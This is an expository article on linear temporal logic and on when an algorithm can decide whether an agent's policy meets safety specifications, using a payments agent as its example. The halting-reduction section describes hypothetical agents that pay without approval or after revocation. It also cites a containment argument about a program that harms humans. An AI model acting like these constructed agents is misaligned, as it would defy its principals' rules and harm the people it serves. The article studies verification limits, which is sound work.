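# Which temporal safety properties of a policy an algorithm can check: restricted and full linear temporal logic

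## Policies, traces and linear temporal logic

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. The agent may be a thermostat, a robot, a trading program or a language model with access to tools. A specification is a rule that the agent's behaviour must obey, such as never making a payment before someone has approved it. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that checks whether every possible behaviour of a system meets its specification, whereas testing checks a sample. Its standard language for specifications over time is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Whether an algorithm can always decide if a policy meets its specification depends on how complex the policies can be and what the specification language can express.

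Some papers use the word "policy" differently. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a policy is the set of outputs that a language model must not produce. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), it is a set of permitted traces. Both are specifications in the terms used above.

### The closed loop and its traces

Everything that responds to the agent's actions is its environment: users, colleagues, a bank's server. Policy and environment together form a closed loop. The policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, the policy observes some or all of that state, and the cycle repeats. For a controller N and a plant P, control theory's words for policy and environment, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one round of the loop as

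u_k = N(x_{k−1}),  x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k),

where x is the state and u the action. Here the starting state fixes everything that follows. Most environments are less predictable, since a client may or may not send a request at any given step, and then the loop can unfold in many ways. Each of them is a trace: one sequence of states or actions that the closed loop can produce.

A specification describes each step using only a few atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at that step. A trace is then a sequence of sets σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ contains the propositions true at step i. Traces are infinite because many agents have no planned end. If a run does stop, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats its final state forever. Some work on language-model agents, including the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), evaluates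 formulas on finite traces instead, which changes their meaning near the end. For example, "at the next step, p" is false at the last step, whatever p is.

An office agent will serve as the example. At each step it can ask a manager for approval, pay, log, reply to a client, or let the step pass. The environment contributes three events: a client's request, and the manager's decisions to approve payments or revoke permission. One trace begins

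{request, log}, {ask}, {approve, log}, {pay}, {log}, {reply}, …

### The operators of LTL

An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies) and with temporal operators. Two temporal operators suffice, X and U, so the whole grammar fits on a line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ.

The other four operators are abbreviations. The table follows the semantics in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022), with W added.

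| Formula | Holds at step i when | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at step i+1 | next, φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j−1 | φ until ψ, and ψ does come |
| F φ, short for true U φ | φ holds at some step j ≥ i | sooner or later, φ |
| G φ, short for ¬F¬φ | φ holds at every step j ≥ i | from now on, always φ |
| φ W ψ, short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at every step j ≥ i | φ until ψ, if ψ ever comes |
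| φ R ψ, short for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) | ψ holds at every step j ≥ i, or at every step from i up to and including one where φ holds | ψ must hold until φ releases it |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. LTL evaluates a formula on one trace at a time, so a formula can require that the agent asks, but not that the agent could have asked and chose not to.

U requires the approval to happen eventually, and W does not. If the manager never approves anything and the agent never pays, (¬pay) U approve is therefore false, while (¬pay) W approve is true.

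### Five specifications for the office agent

| Name | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | no payment before approval | (¬pay) W approve |
| Revocation rule | no payment after revocation | G(revoke → G ¬pay) |
| Delay rule | no payment in the first three steps | ¬pay ∧ X ¬pay ∧ X X ¬pay |
| Logging rule | a log entry at every second step: 0, 2, 4, … | none in LTL |
| Reply rule | every request eventually answered | G(request → F reply) |

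The formulas specify details that the English leaves vague. The approval rule permits a payment in the same step as the approval, and any number of payments after a single approval. The revocation rule forbids all payments from the step of the revocation onward, even if there is a later approval. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of recurring requirements, lists this form as "absence after Q". One of the rules for the email and payments assistant in Ray's paper also has this form: the assistant sends nothing once the user has revoked access.

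### Safety and liveness

Suppose the agent pays at step 1 before any approval has arrived. Nothing that happens later can undo this violation, so the history up to that step is a bad prefix. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a finite word x as a bad prefix for a set L of infinite words if x followed by y lies outside L for every infinite word y. L is a safety property if every infinite word outside L has a bad prefix. The approval, revocation, delay and logging rules are all safety properties, since each violation happens at an identifiable step. The definition covers every possible continuation y, including those that the closed loop could never produce, so whether a specification is a safety property does not depend on the policy.

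The reply rule has no bad prefixes, because a reply may still come however long a request has waited. Alpern and Schneider defined liveness properties as those, like this one, that every finite history can be extended to satisfy. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strong until formula (¬pay) U approve is equivalent to the safety property (¬pay) W approve together with the liveness property F approve. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the one that every trace satisfies.

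"Safety" here describes the form of a violation, not how much harm it does. An emergency line that never answers, for example, breaks only a liveness property. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more broadly, for any formula of LTL, or of two related logics, that constrains an agent's plan. The reply rule would qualify under their definition. The narrow definition is the useful one for asking what an algorithm can check, and in some fragments of LTL, such as Safety LTL, the syntax alone guarantees that every formula meets it.

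### Regular languages and automata

A specification can be any set of traces, not only one defined by a formula. Algorithms work best with sets that a finite automaton recognises. A finite automaton has finitely many states and moves between them as it reads a word letter by letter. For a trace, each letter is the set of propositions true at one step. The automaton accepts a finite word if some run on that word ends in an accepting state. A regular language is a set of finite words that some finite automaton recognises.

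Three states are enough for the approval rule: waiting, approved and violated. From "waiting", a step with an approval leads to "approved", a step with a payment and no approval leads to "violated", and any other step changes nothing. The automaton never leaves "approved" or "violated". If "violated" is the only accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes of the rule. Every safety formula of LTL has a deterministic automaton of this kind, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

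An infinite trace has no last state, so acceptance needs another condition. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The sets of infinite traces that Büchi automata recognise are called the omega-regular languages. An automaton for the reply rule can have two states, "clear" and "pending". It moves from "clear" to "pending" when a step contains a request but no reply, and back to "clear" on a reply. If "clear" is the accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the traces in which every request eventually gets a reply.

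An automaton is nondeterministic if it may have several possible moves on the same letter. Over finite words, a deterministic automaton can always replace a nondeterministic one, but this is not always possible for Büchi automata, which read infinite words. *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences* (Geatti and Montanari, 2023) gives the standard counterexample, which in office terms is "only finitely many payments", F G ¬pay. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton recognises this property because a run can switch after the last payment to a state with no transition on pay, but no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. Safety properties avoid this problem because an automaton on finite words can detect their violations.

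Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but some omega-regular languages have no LTL formula. One of them is the logging rule, even though it is a safety property with a regular set of bad prefixes. The formula log ∧ G(log → X X log) is too strong, because an agent that adds an extra entry at step 1 must then also log at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, which the rule does not require. An automaton can alternate between an "even" and an "odd" state and check for an entry only in the even one, but LTL cannot express this alternation. According to Geatti and Montanari, LTL defines exactly the languages of counter-free automata, in which repeating a word never leads away from a state and then back to it. The one-letter word {log} leads from "even" to "odd" and, when read again, back to "even", and no redesign of the automaton removes this cycle.

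### The checking problem

The model-checking problem is to decide, given a policy, an environment and a specification, whether every trace of the closed loop satisfies the specification. If even one trace violates it, the answer is no. Kupferman and Vardi state the problem for a system with a set of states, a transition relation, a set of initial states and a labelling that gives the propositions true in each state.

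Checking a safety property with a regular set of bad prefixes reduces to a simpler question, reachability, which is whether some trace enters a given set of states. An algorithm runs the bad-prefix automaton alongside the closed loop, letter by letter, and checks whether the automaton can ever enter its violated state. The simplest safety property, G ¬bad, is already a reachability question. No finite piece of a trace can show a violation of the reply rule, so the same reduction is not available for it. In a finite-state system, the algorithm instead looks for a cycle that the system can repeat forever while a request stays pending.

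For policies that choose at random, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses specifications of the form P≥p(φ), which require the traces that satisfy φ to have a total probability of at least p. Even with p = 1, this can differ from requiring every trace to satisfy φ. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step and replies on heads will eventually reply with probability 1, but the trace with tails forever contains no reply. For safety properties, the two requirements are equivalent if each step that the loop can take has positive probability, because every violating trace has a finite bad prefix, which then has positive probability.

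### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable, open

Decidability is a property of a class of systems together with a class of specifications. For a single policy and a single formula, decidability is trivial, because the answer is either yes or no, and a program that just prints the right one is correct. The difficulty is finding one algorithm that is correct for every system and specification in the two classes.

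A checking problem is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input with the correct answer, and undecidable if no algorithm does. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that from a single initial state one can compute the states after one round, two rounds and so on, and check whether each is in the target set of bad states. This search eventually finds a bad state if one is reachable, but never ends if the policy is safe. Reachability is therefore semi-decidable, while avoidance need not be. If avoidance were also semi-decidable, one could alternate between the two searches until one halted, and the problem would be decidable.

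A problem is open if nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide it. A problem can be both semi-decidable and open if a known search confirms every yes answer but nobody knows whether a full decision procedure exists.

Every Safety LTL formula is an LTL formula, so an algorithm for full LTL also handles Safety LTL, and a proof that no algorithm handles Safety LTL also rules out one for full LTL. But an algorithm for a fragment does not show that one exists for full LTL, and undecidability for full LTL does not rule out an algorithm for a fragment. The same reasoning applies to classes of policies. Ray gives an example in which only the class of specifications changes. No algorithm can decide whether a rule is nontrivial when rules can use two counters that go both up and down. An algorithm can decide this for a restricted fragment in which counters only rise, which is still enough to express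 spending caps and revocation rules.

A decidable problem can still take a very long time to solve. LTL model checking for finite systems is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi found that an automaton recognising all the bad prefixes of a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, though the problem stays decidable. To illustrate doubly exponential size, for a formula of length ten, 2 to the power 2¹⁰ is a number with 309 digits. Conversely, an undecidable problem can have easy instances. For example, anyone who reads the code of a policy with no instruction to pay can see that it satisfies the approval rule.

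### The two-counter machine

Most undecidability proofs for policies start from one small device. A two-counter machine is a numbered list of instructions that act on two counters, each holding a whole number from zero upwards. In the version that Schilling and Zimmermann use, the instructions are:

- INC(i): add one to counter i and go to the next line.
- DEC(i): subtract one from counter i, or leave it at zero, and go to the next line.
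- JZ(i, ℓ): if counter i is zero, jump to line ℓ; otherwise go to the next line.
- STOP, on the last line only.

The machine starts at line 0 with both counters at zero, and each configuration (line, counter 0, counter 1) has exactly one successor until the machine stops. For example, in the program with INC(0) on line 0, JZ(1, 0) on line 1 and STOP on line 2, counter 1 is always zero, so the machine jumps back to line 0 forever while counter 0 grows without limit. No configuration ever repeats, so checking for repetitions would not reveal that the machine runs forever.

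No algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts. The proof uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an algorithm. Alan Turing showed that its halting problem is undecidable, and Marvin Minsky proved that two counters can simulate any Turing machine. Cutting the tape at the reading head gives two stacks of zeros and ones. Each stack is a binary number, so one counter can hold it, with a second as scratch space for doubling and halving. This gives four counters, with values a, b, c and d. A single counter can hold all four values as the number 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ·7ᵈ, with one more counter as scratch space.

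One can prove a checking problem undecidable by mechanically translating any two-counter machine into a policy, an environment and a specification from the classes in question, so that some trace violates the specification exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for the checking problem could then decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is impossible. The translation works if the closed loop can store two unbounded whole numbers, raise and lower them, and test them for zero, and the specification can forbid the loop from reaching the STOP line.

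## Writing the specification and testing whether it is a safety property

The specification G ¬stop forbids a program from reaching its last line, so checking even a very simple specification can be undecidable. For weaker policies, more depends on the specification, so a check begins with the specification alone. The checker needs to know which form the specification has, whether it is a safety property, and which automaton recognises its bad prefixes. An algorithm can answer all three questions for every LTL formula, though this sometimes takes a great deal of computation.

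### Restricted forms

The restricted fragments of LTL below use negation normal form, in which ¬ appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. Three rules push negations inwards past the temporal operators: ¬X φ becomes X ¬φ, ¬(φ U ψ) becomes ¬φ R ¬ψ, and ¬(φ R ψ) becomes ¬φ U ¬ψ. Without this step, a formula could use negation to express an operator that doesn't appear in it. For example, ¬G pay means F ¬pay.

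Bounded LTL has X as its only temporal operator:

φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ.

If a formula nests X at most d deep, the first d + 1 steps of a trace settle whether it is true.

Safety LTL adds G and R:

φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | G φ | φ R φ.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) defines the fragment as the formulas in negation normal form without U. This also excludes F, since F φ abbreviates true U φ. The fragment allows the weak until, because φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ R (φ ∨ ψ). Dropping R as well would weaken the fragment because, as Geatti and Montanari note, X and G alone cannot express p R q. X and G also cannot express the approval rule, (¬pay) W approve, because replacing pay by ¬q and approve by p ∧ q turns it into p R q.

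Another form is G α, where α refers only to the present and the past:

α ::= p | ¬α | α ∧ α | Y α | α S α.

Y α ("yesterday") is true if there was a previous step and α held there. α S β ("since") is true if β held at some step up to now and α has held at every step after it. O α ("once") is short for true S α. In this form the approval rule is G(pay → O approve), which means that whenever the agent pays, an approval has arrived at that step or earlier.

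LTL on finite traces has the same grammar as LTL but evaluates formulas on traces that end. It has two versions of "next". The strong version requires a next step, while the weak version is automatically true at the last step. "Weakly next, false" is therefore true only at the last step, and is usually abbreviated *last*. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, show that F G φ is equivalent to F(last ∧ φ) on finite traces. So F G ¬pay, which means "only finitely many payments" on infinite traces, means "no payment at the last step" on finite ones. The logic is still useful for an agent that runs forever, because a formula can describe bad prefixes and the specification can then forbid every infinite trace that has a prefix satisfying the formula.

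Finally, a specification can use any regular language K of finite histories and forbid every trace that begins with a history in K.

Safety LTL, G applied to a past formula, and LTL on finite traces used to describe bad prefixes each express exactly the safety properties that LTL can express. Bounded LTL expresses fewer, and regular languages of bad prefixes express more.

Equally expressive logics can need formulas of very different lengths for the same property. Geatti and Montanari show that some properties have a short formula of the form G α, while every equivalent Safety LTL formula is exponentially longer. In 2023 it was open whether the reverse can happen. They conjecture that it can, and their candidate is a property whose G α formula seems to need a separate case for every order in which n events may arrive.

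### Why Safety LTL covers every safety property in LTL

Zhu and colleagues described it as open whether every safety property in LTL has a Safety LTL formula, and conjectured that it does. Edward Chang, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli had in fact proved this in 1992, but their proof was a sketch that relied on two difficult translations from other publications. Cimatti and colleagues later gave a self-contained proof. It describes the violations of the property and negates the description at the end:

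1. An earlier theorem gives every safety property in LTL the form G α, with α about the past. A trace violates G α exactly when α is false at the end of some finite prefix. LTL on finite traces is as expressive as past formulas, so it has a formula β that describes the same prefixes.
2. On a finite trace, "always φ" means that φ holds until the last step and also at the last step. The proof can therefore replace G φ in β by φ U (φ ∧ last), and it removes R in a similar way.
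3. The formula β may still mention *last*, but an infinite trace has no mark where the bad prefix ends. The proof translates β into first-order logic, with variables that stand for steps, and states that there is a step y up to which β holds. It then rewrites the result as a choice between patterns. Each pattern requires steps x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, with a condition Aᵢ at each step xᵢ and a condition Bᵢ throughout the gap before it. X and U can express such a pattern directly: A₀ ∧ X(B₁ U (A₁ ∧ X(B₂ U A₂ …))).
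4. Negating this formula and pushing the negation inwards turns every U into R, which leaves a formula of Safety LTL.

Step 3 is necessary because *last* adds expressive power on finite traces. The formula a ∧ X(a ∧ last) is true of only one finite trace over the single proposition a, whereas a formula built from X and U without *last* stays true however the trace continues. For bad prefixes, *last* makes no difference because any continuation of a bad prefix is also bad.

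The translation in step 3 can make formulas so long that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds their length. This does not affect decidability, because an algorithm could list all Safety LTL formulas in order of length and test each one for equivalence with the given formula. LTL equivalence is decidable, and the theorem guarantees that the search ends.

If an algorithm can check a class of policies against Safety LTL, an algorithm can also check that class against every LTL formula that is a safety property. Only formulas that are not safety properties can then make full LTL undecidable for the class. Being able to check a class against bounded LTL does not guarantee that an algorithm can check it against every LTL safety property.

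### Where the five specifications fall

| Specification | Most restricted form that expresses it | Formula in negation normal form | Form G α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay rule | bounded LTL | ¬pay ∧ X ¬pay ∧ X X ¬pay | G(pay → Y Y Y true) |
| Revocation rule | Safety LTL, using only G | G(¬revoke ∨ G ¬pay) | G(pay → ¬O revoke) |
| Approval rule | Safety LTL | approve R (¬pay ∨ approve) | G(pay → O approve) |
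| Logging rule | regular language of bad prefixes | none | none |
| Reply rule | full LTL | G(¬request ∨ F reply) | none |

The reply rule has a relative inside Safety LTL. Zhu and colleagues justify their interest in the fragment by noting that it is often not enough for something good to happen eventually, and that a specification should give a deadline. With a deadline of two steps, the reply rule becomes

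G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ X X reply)).

The reply rule with a deadline is a safety property, because two steps without a reply after the step with the request complete a bad prefix. It is also stronger than the original rule. A policy that meets the deadline satisfies the original rule, but a policy that misses the deadline may still satisfy it by answering every request later.

### A safety property that LTL cannot express

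The logging rule has no counter-free automaton and therefore no LTL formula. In 1983 Pierre Wolper gave a more direct argument that does not use automata. Let Tᵢ be the trace in which the agent logs at every step except step i. The logging rule is true of Tᵢ when i is odd and false when i is even. Wolper claimed that an LTL formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on every Tᵢ with i > n. Such a formula therefore cannot distinguish Tₙ₊₁ from Tₙ₊₂, although the logging rule holds on exactly one of them.

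The proof of the claim goes by induction on the formula:

- An atomic proposition depends only on step 0, which looks the same in every Tᵢ with i > 0. The connectives ¬, ∧ and ∨ preserve the claim.
- For X φ, removing the first step turns Tᵢ into Tᵢ₋₁. The formula φ has one X fewer, so the claim for φ applies.
- For φ U ψ, the claim says that φ and ψ each have a constant truth value on all Tᵢ with i > n. If ψ is true there, so is φ U ψ. If both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, then φ U ψ has the same value on Tᵢ as on Tᵢ₋₁, and by repetition the same value on all of them.

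Regular expressions show the same limit. On finite traces, LTL defines exactly the star-free languages, which are those built from single letters by union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator, which repeats a pattern any number of times. A bad prefix of the logging rule is an even number of arbitrary steps, then a step without an entry, then anything. Expressing "an even number of steps" requires the star operator to repeat pairs of steps, and no use of complement can replace it.

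Regular specifications can therefore express some properties that LTL cannot, because they can count steps modulo a number. Regular languages of bad prefixes do not cover all of full LTL, however, since it includes properties that have no bad prefixes, such as the reply rule. Büchi automata can express both kinds of property, as can Wolper's extended temporal logic, which adds operators defined by grammars. A practical alternative is to add to the closed loop a bit that flips at every step and use it as a proposition, *even*. The rule then becomes G(even → log), an ordinary Safety LTL formula.

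### Testing an arbitrary formula

If the negation normal form of a formula contains neither U nor F, the formula is a safety property and no further test is needed. If U or F remains, the formula may still be one. Writing out the abbreviation W in the approval rule gives

((¬pay) U approve) ∨ G ¬pay,

which contains U but means exactly the same as before. A less obvious example adapts one from Geatti and Montanari:

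(G(¬pay ∨ F G log) ∧ G(¬reply ∨ F G ¬log)) ∨ G ¬pay ∨ G ¬reply.

If the agent pays at some step and replies at some step, the large bracket requires it to log at every step from some point on and also to stop logging forever, which is impossible. The formula is therefore true exactly when the agent either never pays or never replies, which is a safety property.

The general test, for a formula φ, has four steps:

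1. Build a Büchi automaton for φ. Its size is at most exponential in the length of φ.
2. Delete every state from which no accepting run starts.
3. Make all remaining states accepting. The new automaton accepts a trace exactly if every finite prefix of the trace has some continuation that satisfies φ.
4. Build a Büchi automaton for ¬φ and check whether any trace is accepted by both this automaton and the one from step 3. If there is none, φ is a safety property.

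If both automata accept a trace, φ is not a safety property, because that trace violates φ but has no bad prefix. Step 4 negates the formula because complementing a Büchi automaton directly is much harder.

The automaton for the reply rule has the states "clear" and "pending". Step 2 keeps both because accepting runs start from each. Step 3 makes both accepting, so the automaton then accepts every trace, including one in which a request never receives a reply. That trace violates the rule, so the rule is not a safety property. For the revocation rule, step 2 deletes the violated state. The remaining states are already accepting, so step 3 changes nothing and the rule is a safety property.

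A. Prasad Sistla proved in 1994 that deciding whether a formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete. The automata may have exponentially many states, but the algorithm can generate them as needed during the search, so it uses only polynomial memory. The proof of PSPACE-hardness reduces validity, the question of whether a formula is true of every trace, to this problem. Let p be a proposition that does not occur in φ. Then φ is valid exactly if φ ∨ F p is a safety property. If φ is valid, the disjunction is true of every trace, so it is trivially a safety property. If φ is false on some trace, the same trace with p always false violates the disjunction. But every prefix of that trace has a continuation in which p becomes true, so the trace has no bad prefix and the disjunction is not a safety property.

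Validity is hard to decide only for sufficiently rich sets of operators. A formula is valid exactly if its negation is unsatisfiable, and *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (Bauland, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) gives the complexity of satisfiability for each set of operators. With the usual connectives, satisfiability is NP-complete if the formula uses only F and G, or only X, and PSPACE-complete if it uses U, or F and X together. If the specification is already a deterministic Büchi automaton, the safety test takes polynomial time.

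### The safety part of a specification

A specification that fails the test may still contain a safety requirement. By Alpern and Schneider's theorem, every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L, and the automaton from step 3 of the test recognises S. To prove the theorem, let S be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has a continuation in P, and let L contain the traces in P and all traces outside S. Since P lies inside S, the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. S is a safety property because any trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P. L is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation in L. If the history has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise the history is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside S and therefore in L. For omega-regular properties, an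 algorithm can compute Büchi automata for both S and L.

Safety LTL can express the safety part of any LTL formula. Every LTL property has a deterministic counter-free automaton. Marking the states from which no accepting run starts turns this automaton into one for bad prefixes without adding any cycles, so the bad prefixes form a star-free language. An algorithm for Safety LTL can therefore check the safety part of every LTL formula, including formulas that are not safety properties.

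If a policy violates the safety part, it violates the whole specification. If it satisfies the safety part, the whole specification may still fail. How much this leaves unchecked depends on the specification:

- For (¬pay) U approve, the check still catches every early payment but no longer requires an approval to arrive.
- For the reply rule, the safety part is true of every trace. An agent that ignores all requests passes.
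- For the conjunction of the revocation rule and the reply rule, the safety part is the revocation rule.

If a policy passes the safety part, every history of the closed loop has some continuation that satisfies the specification, but the loop may never produce it. For example, an agent that never asks for approval and never pays could in principle receive an approval at any moment, but it never will if approvals come only on request. The safety part is weaker than the specification, whereas a deadline is stricter than the reply rule. A policy that violates the safety part therefore violates the specification, and a policy that meets the deadline satisfies the reply rule. If a policy passes the safety part but misses the deadline, neither check gives an answer.

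### The bad-prefix automaton for the revocation rule

Once the checker has a safety property, it builds the automaton that will run alongside the policy. The formula G(revoke → G ¬pay) contains only two propositions, pay and revoke, so there are four kinds of step: neither holds, only pay holds, only revoke holds, or both hold.

The automaton's states are groups of histories, where two histories can share a state if exactly the same continuations turn them into bad prefixes. This gives three states. In "open", nobody has revoked permission yet, and a payment alone does no harm. In "revoked", permission has been revoked but no violation has occurred, and the next payment completes a bad prefix. In "violated", a violation has occurred, and every continuation is bad. No smaller automaton works, because one step with a payment makes a "revoked" history bad but not an "open" one, and only "violated"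 histories are already bad.

The transitions follow from the formula:

| State | Neither | Pay alone | Revoke alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open (initial) | open | open | revoked | violated |
| revoked | revoked | violated | revoked | violated |
| violated (accepting) | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The entry for "both" in the first row is "violated" because the formula forbids payments from the step of the revocation onwards. Changing the entry to "revoked" would permit a payment in that step. On the history {pay}, {log}, {revoke}, {reply}, {pay}, the automaton passes through open, open, open, revoked, revoked and violated. It accepts after the fifth step, so the whole history is a bad prefix.

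### How large these automata can become

For a deterministic Büchi automaton, it is enough to mark the states from which no accepting run starts. This does not work for a nondeterministic one, because one run may reach such a state while another run on the same history can still be accepting. The construction must instead track the set of states that runs on the history could have reached, and accept only when no state in the set has an accepting run. An automaton with m states has 2ᵐ such sets. A formula of length n can need a Büchi automaton with exponentially many states in n, which explains the double exponential that Kupferman and Vardi found.

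| Starting point | Worst-case size of a deterministic bad-prefix automaton |
|---|---|
| deterministic Büchi automaton with m states | about m |
| nondeterministic Büchi automaton with m states | exponential in m |
| LTL safety formula of length n | at most 2^(2^O(n)), and for some formulas at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) |
| G α, with α a past formula of length n | 2^O(n) |

Here O(n) means at most a constant times n for large n, and Ω(√n) means at least a constant times √n.

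Past formulas avoid an exponential blowup in the size of the automaton because they can be evaluated without considering what comes next. The automaton only has to store which past subformulas were true at the previous step. In G(pay → ¬O revoke), for example, O revoke is true now if revoke is true now or O revoke was true one step ago, so one bit of memory is enough. The automaton is in "open" when the bit is off and "revoked" when it is on, and adding "violated" gives the same three states as before. However, translating a Safety LTL formula into the form G α may make it much longer, which can offset the saving.

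Kupferman and Vardi avoid one exponential blowup in another way, by using an automaton that accepts only some of the bad prefixes. They call a bad prefix informative if it already satisfies the negated formula when that formula is evaluated on the prefix alone, with every subformula G ψ counted as false because no finite prefix can confirm it. For example, the formula G(¬pay ∨ (X log ∧ X ¬log)) is equivalent to G ¬pay, because nobody can both log and not log at the next step. A history that ends with the first payment is therefore a bad prefix, but it is not informative, because the negated formula also refers to the step after the payment. It becomes informative one step later.

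An automaton that recognizes only informative prefixes can be exponentially smaller than one that recognizes all bad prefixes. Geatti and Montanari prove that every trace violating a Safety LTL formula has an informative prefix, so the smaller automaton still detects every violation, though sometimes a few steps late. For the formula above that mixes payments, replies and log entries, the smaller automaton detects no violations. To satisfy that formula's negation, a trace must satisfy one of two alternatives, and both contain G, so no finite prefix is informative. Rewriting the formula as G ¬pay ∨ G ¬reply removes the problem.

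## Policies that are arbitrary programs

If the policy can be any computer program, no algorithm can check G ¬pay, even though its bad-prefix automaton has only two states. The automaton moves from one state to the other at the first payment. Only trivial specifications, which every trace satisfies or every trace violates, need fewer states.

### The halting reduction

Take any program M that needs no input, and build an office agent that simulates M in its memory. At each step the agent does the following:

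1. It carries out one more instruction of M.
2. If M is still running, it lets the step pass.
3. If M has halted, it pays.

The agent ignores the client and the manager, and pays only when M halts. If M halts after 500 instructions, for example, the agent pays at its 500th step. G ¬pay therefore holds exactly when M never halts. The code of M can be turned into the code of the agent mechanically, so an algorithm that could check every program against G ¬pay could also decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

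*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a cruder version, in which a program runs an arbitrary Turing machine until it halts and then harms humans. The difficulty remains even if the agent always responds promptly, because the simulation can be spread over the agent's steps.

G ¬pay belongs to Safety LTL and has the form G α, so the problem is undecidable for both of these fragments, for regular languages of bad prefixes and for full LTL. The same construction works for other specifications if the agent behaves differently before and after M halts:

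| Specification | Environment | While M runs | After M halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | manager never approves | pass | pay |
| Revocation rule | manager revokes at step 0 | pass | pay |
| Logging rule | any | log at every step | stop logging |
| Reply rule with a two-step deadline | request at every step | reply at every step | stop replying |
| Reply rule | request at every step | reply at every step | stop replying |

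In every row, the agent satisfies the specification exactly when M never halts. Checking the reply rule remains undecidable even with a deadline, because the deadline doesn't limit the number of requests. The table omits the delay rule because the agent can violate it only in the first three steps.

This difference holds generally. Let φ be an LTL formula about actions that the agent fully controls, and call a finite history unsettled if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it. If unsettled histories have a maximum length, φ is equivalent to a formula of bounded LTL. If they can be arbitrarily long, some infinite trace has only unsettled prefixes. Since φ has a finite automaton, at least one such trace w eventually repeats a cycle, so a program can follow it. Suppose the agent follows w while M runs and, if M halts, switches to a continuation on which φ has the opposite truth value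 from its value on w. Whether the agent satisfies φ then depends on whether M halts. So an algorithm can check all program policies against such a formula only if the formula is equivalent to a bounded one.

Restricting the specification to safety properties still helps in one way. As with reachability, a search through longer and longer histories eventually finds a violation if there is one. For the reply rule, no search can always confirm that an agent satisfies the rule, and none can always confirm that an agent violates it. The agent in the last row satisfies the rule exactly when M never halts. An agent that stays silent while M runs and replies at every step afterwards violates the rule exactly when M never halts. A search that could always confirm either answer would therefore confirm non-halting for every program that never halts, which would make the halting problem decidable.

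### Formulas with a fixed horizon

If a formula nests X at most d deep, a checker can run the policy for d + 1 steps on every possible sequence of events. In the office environment, each of three events may or may not occur at each step, which gives eight possibilities per step and 8³ = 512 sequences for the delay rule. If the policy tosses coins, the checker also tries every outcome of the tosses. The method is exact but quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, since 100 steps give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences.

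The method requires that the policy always finishes choosing its action. Suppose an agent simulates a program M to the end before its first action and then pays. The agent pays only if M halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether the agent ever pays at its first step. An algorithm also can't decide whether an arbitrary program always finishes choosing. But a designer can guarantee that a policy's steps always end by adding a timer that lets the step pass when the policy takes too long.

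A time limit on the whole run makes G ¬pay decidable. Amer and colleagues note that if a program always halts within a number of steps computable from its text, one can decide whether it performs a harmful action by running it. A time limit on each step isn't enough, because the agent in the halting reduction needs only a little computation per step.

### Rice's theorem for traces

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of the function a program computes. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem concerns the results programs return, but an agent can do harm without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues prove a version for traces.

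A program's behaviour is the sequence of actions, finite or infinite, that it performs on each input. A set of programs is behavioural if any two programs with the same behaviour are either both in the set or both outside it. A theorem states that every behavioural set is undecidable, except the empty set and the set of all programs.

To prove it, suppose first that no program in the set stays silent on every input, and let q be any program in the set. For a given M, we can build a program that simulates M without acting and, if M halts, then behaves exactly like q. This program is in the set if M halts, and otherwise it is silent and outside the set. If the set contains the silent programs, the same argument applies to its complement.

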